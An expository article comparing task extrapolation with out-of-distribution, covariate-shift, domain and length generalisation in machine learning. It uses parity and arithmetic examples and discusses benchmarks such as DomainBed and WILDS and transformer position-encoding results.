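# Task extrapolation compared with length, compositional and out-of-distribution generalisation in learned systems

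## Tasks, inputs and what can lie outside the training data

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a finite set of examples. Generalisation is how well the model then performs on cases outside that set. Classical theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, but in practice they often do not. A classifier trained on daytime photographs may be given photographs taken at night, and a model trained to add five-digit numbers may be given fifty-digit ones. A model that has learned to sort a list and to reverse a list may have to do one after the other, and a model trained on the paths of slow cannonballs may have to predict the path of a fast one. Researchers study these cases under different names, and it matters whether the names reflect real differences, because success with one kind of novelty may be weak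 evidence of success with another.

### The rule and the input

Most of the distinctions rely on writing a task as a function f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the task descriptor, which determines the rule that applies. Multiplying by 3 and multiplying by 7 are two tasks from one family, with θ = 3 and θ = 7. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, use this notation to separate generalising to unseen inputs within a task from generalising to unseen tasks. Research on transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one problem for another, makes a similar division. In the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a domain consists of the possible inputs and their probabilities, while a task consists of the possible labels and the function that predicts them.

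Sparse parity illustrates the difference between tasks and inputs. The input is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and the answer is 1 if a few hidden positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. With 10 bits and 3 hidden positions, the descriptor is a set such as {2, 5, 9}. The string 0100100010 has ones at all three of those positions, so the answer is 1. Changing bit 9 makes the answer 0, while changing bit 1 does not affect it. There are 1,024 possible strings and (10 × 9 × 8) / 6 = 120 possible sets of hidden positions, hence 120 tasks. The rule is easy to state but hard to learn, because a model that has found only two of the three positions still does no better than guessing on random strings.

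How a model obtains θ varies between experiments. If training covers only {2, 5, 9}, the model stores these positions in its weights. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) likewise treats hidden positions as something a model must learn during training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) instead prefix the input with symbols that name the operations to perform, which makes the descriptor explicit. In a third setup, the model sees only solved examples and has to infer the rule.

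Most of this work uses transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, which process a sequence of symbols by weighing, at each position, information from other positions. Transformers can often learn in context, which means they infer a task from solved examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input without any change to their weights. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) distinguishes recognising a task from training from adapting to a novel one. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For parity on {2, 5, 9}, these could be the running parity after each hidden position, which is 1, 0, 1 for the string above.

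### Inside and outside the training support

The support of a training distribution is everything that has a non-zero probability of appearing in training. If training draws the input pairs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) with probability one third each, those three pairs are the support. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines several ways a test can depart from the training distribution.

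- **Out-of-distribution** means that the test distribution differs from the training one. A test that draws (1, 1) nine times in ten is out-of-distribution, although it contains nothing that training could not have produced.
- **Out-of-support** means that the test gives positive probability to something with zero probability in training, such as (1, 3).
- **Out-of-combination** covers (2, 2). The number 2 has occurred in each slot, but never in both at once.

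Out-of-combination is a special case of out-of-support, since (2, 2) had zero probability in training, and every out-of-support test is also out-of-distribution. "Out-of-distribution generalisation" in a paper may therefore refer to anything from a mild reweighting of the training inputs to kinds of input that were excluded from training.

The same vocabulary applies to tasks, with θ in place of x. A task can be new to the model and still lie inside the support. If training draws tasks at random from all 120 parities and happens to draw only 60, the other 60 are unseen but still in the support. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) makes this point with linear regression, where the descriptor is a vector of coefficients. A new vector from the same distribution gives a new task, but the task distribution shifts only if the vectors come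 from a different distribution.

### Five ways to be new in one family of tasks

The parity family has room for most kinds of novelty. Unless the table says otherwise, training uses 10-bit strings from fair coin flips.

| What is new | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted input | Each bit is 1 with probability 0.5 | Same tasks; each bit is 1 with probability 0.9 |
| Longer input | 10-bit strings, hidden positions {2, 5, 9} | 20-bit strings, hidden positions {2, 5, 9} |
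| New combination in the task | The 112 tasks that do not hide 4 and 6 together | The 8 tasks that do |
| New position in the task | The 84 tasks that never hide position 5 | The 36 tasks that do |
| More hidden positions | The 120 tasks with three hidden positions | The 210 tasks with four |

The shifted input is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule from input to output does not. Strings with at least eight ones make up about 5% of the training distribution and 93% of the test distribution, but every test string was still possible in training. The most extreme case is the string of ten ones, which is about 357 times as likely in testing as in training. Guarantees for out-of-distribution performance usually require this ratio to be bounded. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves one such guarantee and states that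 it does not apply when the test includes points that never occur in training. If the training strings had never contained more than five ones, strings with eight or more would have been outside the support of the training distribution, and the guarantee would not have applied.

A training set of 10-bit strings cannot contain a 20-bit string, so any 20-bit input is out-of-support. The task is the same in the sense that the same three positions matter, but the model has to ignore 17 bits instead of 7.

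In the remaining rows, the strings look ordinary and only θ is new. For the new combination, 28 of the 112 training tasks hide position 4 without 6 and another 28 hide 6 without 4, so the model has practised with each position separately. A position that no training task hides is harder. Bit 5 was present in every training string but never affected an answer, so training encouraged the model to ignore it. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested a held-out pair and a milder version of the held-out position on this family, and accuracy differed greatly between the two.

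A task with four hidden positions is harder to classify because the answer depends on how θ is written. If θ is a list of three slots, the task needs a fourth slot, which training never contained. If θ is a row of ten on/off switches, each switch has been both on and off in training, and the same task is just a new combination of settings.

A new descriptor may not define a new task. There are 720 ordered lists of hidden positions, but (2, 5, 9) and (9, 5, 2) give identical answers on every string, so training a model on one and testing it on the other shows very little about whether it can perform new tasks. Pruthi and colleagues found this problem in tests that chain string operations such as sorting and filtering, where different sequences of operations can compute the same function. They argue that a test composition should count as unseen only if its overall mapping from input to output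 is new.

### Task extrapolation

In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) define task extrapolation, their term for generalisation to new θ, as generalisation to target tasks outside the support of the training task distribution. They claim that it is distinct from out-of-distribution, out-of-support, length and compositional generalisation as usually understood. In those settings, they write, test inputs are longer than the training inputs or are unions of them, whereas in task extrapolation "the task-defining structure itself lies outside the training support."

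In the opening example, a cannon's training data hold trajectories for launch velocities between 30 and 60, and the target needs a velocity of 65. Velocity is part of the descriptor, while the input x is the horizontal distance at which the ball's height is to be predicted. At an angle of 45 degrees and without air resistance, a shot at 60 lands about 367 units away and a shot at 65 about 431. A model that in effect treats every velocity above 60 as 60 will therefore predict a landing point about 64 units short, even if it is accurate for every velocity in its training data.

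The contrast with length and composition needs some care because both words also appear in the definition of task extrapolation. Ousherovitch and Wang study three regimes: parameter, length and compositional extrapolation. Their "length" refers to the task, meaning a polynomial of degree 9 after training on lower degrees, or a parity with six hidden positions after training on two to five. Their "composition" is a new pairing of known functions, such as a sine applied to a polynomial when training had only the reverse order. The last three rows of the table are therefore all task extrapolation in their sense, but the longer string is not. The distinction depends on whether the novelty is in x or in θ, so it is only as clear as the separation between the two.

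The paper also describes the boundary in three ways, which can conflict. The introduction uses the support of the training distribution, the formal set-up uses the convex hull (the region that the training descriptors enclose), and an appendix counts a descriptor as outside if it is further than some distance ε from all the training ones. If a cannon's training velocities run from 30 to 40 and from 50 to 60, then 45 has zero probability in training but lies inside the hull. With ε = 2, a velocity of 61 counts as covered, although it is outside both the support and the hull. Parity tasks written as ten switches are corners of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner lies in the hull of the others, so the hull criterion would class even a randomly omitted task as extrapolation. Support is the more usable criterion for discrete families.

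Other papers have used both the phrase "task extrapolation" and the idea behind it. *Task Parameter Extrapolation via Learning Inverse Tasks from Forward Demonstrations* (2026) uses it for a robot that must reverse a movement at settings where it has seen only the forward version. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe their question as out-of-distribution generalisation "at the level of tasks instead of samples". *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) examined shifts in tasks and shifts in inputs (covariate shifts) separately, and found that a simple transformer tolerated the task shifts easily but not the input shifts. That is some reason to keep x and θ separate, and not to assume that novelty in θ is always harder to handle.

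### Why the training data cannot settle the answer

Outside the support, the training data alone do not determine the right answer. In the earlier example of pairs of numbers, suppose the correct outputs are 3 for (1, 1), 5 for (1, 2) and 6 for (2, 1). If the two slots contribute by addition, the output for (2, 2) is 5 + 6 − 3 = 8. If they contribute by multiplication, it is 5 × 6 / 3 = 10. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed because the information given is compatible with many solutions. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) make the general point in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the true function could behave in infinitely many ways beyond the region the data cover.

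Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, work this out for bit strings. Suppose the hidden positions are {2, 5, 9} but bit 5 is 0 in every training string. Training then covers at most 512 of the 1,024 strings. Even if a learner has seen all 512, there are 2^512 functions that match everything it saw and differ from one another only on the other half. In the paper's notation, which writes 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, each has the form f(x) + (1 − x₅)Δ(x). The factor (1 − x₅) is zero on every training string, so Δ can be anything.

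The architecture and training procedure still determine which function a trained network learns. Abbe and colleagues prove that some simplified networks are biased towards solutions that multiply together as few bits as possible, and they observe the same bias in one type of transformer. In this example, that solution would be parity on {2, 9}, which is right on all the training strings and wrong on all the other 512.

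More data of the same kind would not help. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that a learner can fail outside the training support even when that support contains infinitely many points, if none of them falls where the candidate rules differ. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the usual measure of change in the labelling rule becomes ill-defined when the training and test supports do not match, so it is unclear what it would mean to check that the rule had stayed the same.

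Solved examples at test time reduce the problem for tasks but do not remove it. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each random example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. Ten examples will usually single out one task among the 120, but only for a learner that already assumes the answer is one of them. A learner whose candidates are the 84 tasks that do not hide position 5 will run out of candidates when the true task does hide it. A learner that allows any function of ten bits will still have 2^1014 candidates left after ten distinct examples.

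Every extrapolation method therefore relies on an assumption from outside the data. Dakhmouche and Gorji prefer functions that obey simpler differential equations. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that the parts of an input interact in a simple, roughly multiplicative way. In the example of the pairs, this assumption would favour 10 over 8. Ousherovitch and Wang assume that tasks are related by changes that recur among the training tasks. Their algorithm, the Relational Task Extrapolator, predicts an unseen task by applying one of these changes to a known task.

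## Shifted input distributions

A hospital may use a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from other hospitals, whose stains and scanners differ from its own. In such cases, the task stays the same and only the inputs change.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and an output y factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses these factors to define three kinds of shift.

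- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same.
- **Concept shift**, or concept drift: P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same.

Covariate shift leaves the task intact, while concept shift changes it. Task-level shifts are concept shifts. For example, if the hidden positions of a parity task change from {2, 5, 9} to {2, 5, 8}, the correct answer changes for half of all strings, even though the distribution of strings stays the same.

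Label shift can change the best answer for an input as well as how often that input occurs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) and *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) use the example of a disease whose prevalence can vary between hospitals while the symptoms it causes stay the same. Suppose that 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have a cough. Where 10% of patients are sick, a coughing patient is sick with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. Where half are sick, the figure is 89%, so the best diagnosis for the same cough changes from healthy to sick. This cannot happen when the input fully determines the output, as in parity. Making strings with the answer 1 more common changes how often each string occurs but not its answer, so label shift is then a special case of covariate shift.

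### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift the best possible classifier stays the same, but ordinary training may still be biased, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes. A model that cannot fit everything has to accept errors somewhere, and ordinary training places them according to the training mix of inputs. Importance weighting corrects the mix by multiplying the loss on each training example by w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x). The expected weighted loss is then

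Σ P_train(x) · [P_test(x) / P_train(x)] · loss(x) = Σ P_test(x) · loss(x),

which is the expected loss on the test distribution.

The method is right on average but can be unreliable on a finite sample. In the earlier covariate shift on 10-bit strings, the string of ten ones has a weight of 357, and a string with five ones has a weight of 0.006. Among 1,000 training strings, the string of ten ones appears about once, and that one example accounts for about a third of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted strings are equivalent to about 7 unweighted ones. Much existing work on unbounded weights assumes that they are known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

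The cancellation in the formula also requires P_train(x) to be positive wherever P_test(x) is. An input with zero training probability never appears in the training data, so it has no training loss to reweight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss equals the test loss for every classifier if the training support covers the test support. Otherwise, the weighted loss is always lower than the test loss because it omits errors on the uncovered part.

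Their illustration uses four squares in a two-by-two grid. The training data covers only the left two, with red points above and blue points below, while the test data covers all four equally. Every training point gets the same weight of 1/2, so the weighting does not affect which classifier comes out best. If the squares on the right have the same colours as their neighbours, a horizontal boundary is correct everywhere. If the colours are reversed, that boundary is wrong on the whole right half and accuracy is 50%. Fang and colleagues propose adding labelled examples from the uncovered region to the training data, which worked in both cases with one labelled point per square.

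Even inside the support, importance weights may have little effect on deep networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting influences a network early in training, but the effect fades with further passes over the data if the network can separate the training classes. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, weighting has few errors left to redistribute.

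### What networks do beyond the support

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed what happens outside the support in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so in any direction the function is a straight line far enough out. They proved that for an extremely wide two-layer network trained in tiny steps, the slope along any ray from the origin settles to a constant, and the deviation from that constant shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, starting almost at the edge of the data.

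In the cannon example from the previous section, landing distance grows with the square of velocity. Suppose a network takes velocity as an input, fits the range from 30 to 60 perfectly, and continues beyond it in a straight line at the slope it had reached at 60. Its prediction will be about 3 units short at a velocity of 65, but 367 units short at 120, where the ball lands 1,468 units away.

Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks did extrapolate linear functions, provided the training data extended in all directions from the origin. Their errors were much larger when one input dimension was constant in training or some dimensions were always negative. Networks with tanh units, which follow an S-shaped curve, extrapolated tanh functions but not others. Two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics,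 but four-layer ones did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. The networks that succeeded in these experiments did so because their architecture matched the target function, and such a match is one form of the assumption from outside the training data that all extrapolation needs.

### Convex hulls in high dimensions

Another common definition of extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training examples instead of the support. A model interpolates at points inside the hull and extrapolates everywhere else. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that this makes nearly every prediction on high-dimensional data an extrapolation. It cites a theorem that, when points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)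 / d. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion examples, and a CIFAR photograph has 3,072 dimensions.

Compressing the images did not reliably keep test images inside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues used a pretrained network to describe each image with 512 numbers, then tested random subsets of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for the large photograph collection ImageNet and 0% for CIFAR. Image classifiers still perform well on test images outside the hull, so the researchers conclude that lying outside it is a poor indicator of whether a model will generalise.

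Those test images may still lie within the support. In the ball example, training and test points come from the same distribution and every test point is in its support, but the hull of the finite sample is too small. Hull membership also depends on how the data are described. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) kept only the directions that account for 99% of the variation in its training data, and found between 46.0% and 99.6% of test points inside the hull, depending on the dataset. For one dataset, restoring all 14 features reduced the share to 1.3%.

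The hull criterion for tasks, which already failed for parity, therefore also becomes unreliable for continuous task descriptors with many dimensions.

Distance from the training data gives a more graded measure of extrapolation. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) puts the extent of extrapolation for CIFAR-10 at about 27% of the diameter of the training set's convex hull, and argues that the test images are not too far outside it. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which studies networks that write programs, uses the distance from each test case to its nearest training example to check that its extrapolation tests are really new. But distance alone is not enough to tell how wrong a prediction could be.

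### Extrapolation uncertainty

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define the extrapolation uncertainty U(δ) of a class of models. It is the largest disagreement, at any input within distance δ of the training support, between two models in the class that agree everywhere on that support. For language models, the inputs are stretches of text, and disagreement is the total variation distance between predictions of the next token (a word or part of one). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of next tokens, and it runs from 0 to 1. U(δ) is zero when δ is zero and never falls as δ grows. A class is extrapolable if U(δ) is zero at every distance.

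The uncertainty depends heavily on the function class. *Let Time Tell* (2026) lists three cases for functions with numerical outputs. The uncertainty is zero for linear functions, since enough training points fix the whole line. For functions whose slope is at most L in either direction, it is 2Lδ at a distance δ beyond the data, because one function can rise at the maximum rate from the edge of the data while another falls at that rate. With L = 3 and δ = 2, two such functions can differ by 12. The uncertainty is infinite for functions that only have to keep increasing, since these can rise arbitrarily fast.

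Parity is close to the worst case. In the earlier example where bit 5 is always 0 in training, the rules {2, 5, 9} and {2, 9} fit the training data equally well but give opposite answers whenever bit 5 is 1. A string with bit 5 set to 1 can be one bit away from the training support, so U(1) is 1 for any class that contains both rules.

Low uncertainty does not guarantee accuracy. The class of linear functions has no uncertainty, but every function in it is wrong about the cannon. Cen and colleagues propose inserting synonyms at random into a text before the model predicts the next token, both in training and in use. They prove that uncertainty disappears if the random changes give every unseen text the same distribution of altered versions as some text seen in training. A procedure that replaced every text with the same sentence would also meet this condition, but the resulting model would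 ignore its input.

The measure comes from *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023), which describes a case in which the training data do contain information about what lies outside their range. In this case, random noise affects the input before the function applies, so a cannon set to 60 sometimes fires at 63. The spread of landing points at a setting of 60 then reveals something about velocities above 60. The paper's method models this whole spread instead of only its average, and it can extrapolate under further assumptions, such as that the function always increases.

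### DomainBed and WILDS

Domain generalisation research tries to train models that work in domains absent from training, such as a new hospital or drawing style. By 2020 researchers had developed many specialised methods but tested them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare them fairly, with seven image datasets and nine algorithms. In one dataset, PACS, a model trains on three of four domains (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and is tested on the fourth. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training data and minimises the average error.

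The comparison involved training 45,900 networks. ERM averaged 67.0% across the datasets and the best alternative 67.2%, while the other seven ranged from 65.5% to 67.1%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength to a larger network, varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. The way they chose settings also affected the results on Colored MNIST, where the relation between image and label changes with the domain, so the shift is partly one of concept. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain, scored 51.8% there against ERM's 52.0%. When the researchers chose settings using data from the test domain, which would not be available in a real deployment, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%.

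WILDS, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), replaced artificial shifts with ten datasets from practical applications. It treats data as a mixture of domains and separates two cases. In domain generalisation, the test domains do not appear in training. In subpopulation shift, all the test domains appear in training but in different proportions, and the score is usually the model's performance on the group where it does worst. The table compares ordinary training with Group DRO, a method that puts extra weight on the domain with the highest loss.

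| Dataset and measure | What changes | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, shifted | Group DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumour detection, accuracy | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam: animal species, F1 score | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Py150: code completion, accuracy | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, accuracy | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

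Group DRO helped only on CivilComments, the benchmark's one pure case of subpopulation shift. This fits the theory of reweighting, because CivilComments was the only dataset whose training data covered all the test groups, but one dataset is weak evidence. The benchmark gives little evidence of how common such drops are, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets that had them and left out several realistic shifts that did little harm. For some datasets, they also trained models on a mixture that included the test domains. These models were more accurate on the same test data, so the drops on those datasets can't be explained simply by harder test data.

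### Domain generalisation in 2025 and 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed's finding with turning attention to the rigour of evaluation. Newer methods have achieved modest gains. On four of the DomainBed datasets, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists scores of 59.8% for ERM and 51.1% to 61.9% for eight specialised methods on the same network. ERM on a small transformer also scored 61.9%, so changing the network raised the score as much as the best of those methods did.

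Some gains also depend on training only part of the network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets with most of the network frozen. When the whole network was trained, its method scored 95.0% on the photographs in PACS, compared with 95.1% for ERM, although this check covered only one test domain.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested whether a language model's success on one shifted test set predicts its success on another. After controlling for in-distribution accuracy, it found no clear trend in the correlations between test sets, so a good score on a single out-of-distribution test is weak evidence of general robustness.

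The test domain may also not be new to the model. Most image models are first pretrained on a large general collection, so a benchmark that withholds photographs from the final stage of training does not remove them from pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how far apart the domains in standard benchmarks are and found them poorly separated. It suggests that pretraining data may have included test material.

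*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) split the DomainBed images by how well they align with pretraining. CLIPood, a method for adapting a model pretrained on captioned web images, scored 84.7% on the well-aligned images and 57.1% on the rest. Its score of 78.1% on the full benchmark combines these two very different results. Alignment is only indirect evidence of pretraining coverage, since a poorly aligned image may just be hard to recognise. Specialised methods still beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by up to 10% on the poorly aligned images, so pretraining does not account for all of their benefit.

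ImageNet-C is a widely used test that distorts photographs with effects such as blur and compression. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that images scraped from the web already contain most of these distortions, so high scores may reflect exposure during training. Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions designed to be new even to models trained on web-scale data. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on it, and prior exposure is less likely to explain this result.

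## Longer inputs

Length generalisation means performing a trained task on inputs longer than those in training. A person who can add 10-digit numbers can add 20-digit ones by the same procedure, but a transformer often cannot. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) reports that transformers trained on ordinary addition did no better than chance on examples five or more tokens longer than those in training.

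### Why a longer sum can fail

Attention compares tokens mainly by their content, so most transformers also receive a code for each token's position. In the simplest scheme, every position has its own learned vector. Adding two 10-digit numbers takes up 33 positions, including the plus and equals signs and an 11-digit answer, while adding two 20-digit numbers takes up 63. If a model trains only on the shorter sums, the vectors for positions 34 to 63 keep their random starting values.

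Untrained position codes are only part of the problem. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained all the codes by packing several examples into each training context and shifting them at random, but their models still failed at addition on longer inputs.

Attention also spreads over more tokens as the input grows. Each token gets a score, and its share of the attention is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose the token the model needs scores 4 points higher than every other token. When the model adds two 10-digit numbers, it has 22 tokens to attend to as it writes the first digit of the answer, and the token it needs gets 72% of the attention. With 20-digit numbers that token gets 57%, and with 100-digit numbers 21%.

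Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) note in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that, with exact arithmetic and weights of limited size, the influence of a fixed number of nearby tokens approaches zero as the input grows. Their theoretical model multiplies the position-dependent part of the score by the logarithm of the input length so that nearby tokens can keep their influence.

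A model may also learn a shortcut that works only at the training lengths. Suppose it trains on two-digit sums written with the last digit first, so that 47 + 35 = 082 becomes 74+53=280. To write the first digit of the answer, it has to add 5 and 7, which are three and six places back. The same distances work for the next digit, so "add the digits three and six places back, plus any carry" fits every training sum. In 147 + 235, which becomes 741+532=, the digits at those distances are 3 and 1, so the model writes 4 instead of 2.

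The correct distances for n-digit numbers are n + 1 and 2n + 2, which gives 11 and 22 for 10 digits, and 21 and 42 for 20 digits. A model trained on a mixture of lengths can't rely on one fixed pair of distances, but it could still learn a separate pair for each training length. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on 10-digit sums made related errors on 11-digit ones, often adding digits next to the correct ones.

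Models normally write the answer from left to right, which allows another shortcut, this time in carrying. The sum 381 + 618 is 999, but 381 + 619 is 1000, so a change in the last digit can affect every digit of the answer. Such cases are rare in random sums. The next pair of digits to the right determines whether there is a carry unless the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A model that looks only three pairs ahead can therefore determine the carry 99.9% of the time, and training on random sums does little to teach it to look further.

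### The RASP conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks allow length generalisation. They used RASP, a programming language published in 2021 whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One kind of operation changes each symbol separately. Another tests pairs of positions, such as by checking whether their symbols match, and averages the values at the positions that pass, much as attention does. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

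Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. According to the conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

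- **Realisability:** one transformer, with one set of weights, can perform the task at every length.
- **Simplicity:** a short RASP-L program can express the solution.
- **Diversity:** no shorter program fits the training data but fails on other inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets these conditions. The program looks up the two endpoints and the last number written, then either adds one or stops, whatever the length of the sequence. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. Models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all, as the diversity condition suggests.

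Whether a model can copy strings longer than those it was trained on can depend on whether their symbols repeat. If every symbol in a string is different, the model can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and write the one that follows. Models trained on such strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. In a string made of only two symbols, each occurs many times, so the model has to keep track of its exact position, and the models failed on longer strings of this kind.

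The conjecture also suggests how to make a task easier. One way is to add index hints, which label matching digits with markers, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. The model can then find the right digits by matching markers instead of calculating distances. Another is to write the answer in reverse, so that each digit depends only on two input digits and the previous carry. With both changes, most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran through the whole sum.

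With hints but the normal digit order, models generalised on random sums and failed on these long carries. Training on a balanced mix of carry lengths fixed this, since a model that looked only a few digits ahead no longer fitted the training data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used the conjecture to choose changes that then worked, which is stronger support for it than a list of tasks that it happens to sort correctly.

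A weakness is that failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) says only that addition, parity and copying have no known RASP-L program. Its method adds a loop by applying the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for larger problems, and it generalised better than the baselines.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a precisely defined language for counting the positions that meet a condition and comparing the counts. It proved that an idealised learner eventually generalises to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program, but did not establish how long the training inputs must be. Being able to perform a task at each length separately is not enough for length generalisation. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*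 (2025), a transformer can be built to copy strings of any fixed length, but length generalisation on copying is unlikely.

### Position encodings and the 2024 addition result

Many position encodings represent the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to distance. The T5 encoding learns an adjustment for each distance up to a limit and uses a single adjustment for all longer distances. Rotary encoding (RoPE), common in current language models, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position.

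FIRE divides the logarithm of the distance by the logarithm of the current position, with some learned constants, and passes the result through a small network. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is. Randomised encoding can be added to these schemes. It labels the tokens in a short training input with increasing position numbers from a much larger range, such as 3, 8, 21 and 40, so that the model has already trained on large position numbers when it is tested on longer inputs.

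In 2024 Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined FIRE and randomised positions with reversed digits and index hints. They trained models with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten models scored above 98% on 100-digit sums, which are 2.5 times as long as the longest sums in training. The earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite reached at most 1.5 times the training length.

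Ten models were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All had almost no training error and were perfect on new sums of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training data also had a large effect on this accuracy. Accuracy at the training lengths therefore did not predict which models would generalise, and the best result of the ten overstates what a single training run was likely to achieve.

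No single position encoding was best for every purpose. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that FIRE worked better than no position encoding, although earlier work on simple algorithmic tasks had got better results with none. A transformer that generates text can infer some of the token order without position encoding, because each token attends only to earlier ones.

### Which training length is enough

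Theorists in 2026 looked for a length N such that a model that is right on all inputs up to N must be right on all longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) assumes an ideal learner that is given an upper limit on the size of the correct rule and the right answer for every string up to length N. The learner picks a rule within the size limit that fits all of these answers. N is long enough if any two different rules within the limit disagree on at least one string of length N or less.

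Whether anyone can calculate such an N depends on how the transformer rounds numbers. A transformer that does not round inside attention can attend equally to every token, however long the input, and so compare counts of any size. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient N for these transformers from the size of the rule, even when they have only two layers.

The proof encodes equations as strings. For x × y = z, a string might have 2 x's and then 3 blocks, each with 2 z's and one y, for 6 z's in total. A C-RASP program can check such a string by comparing counts, and it accepts some string only if the equations have a solution. If N were computable, testing all strings up to N would reveal whether any given system of polynomial equations has a solution in whole numbers. The solution of Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no algorithm can do this in general.

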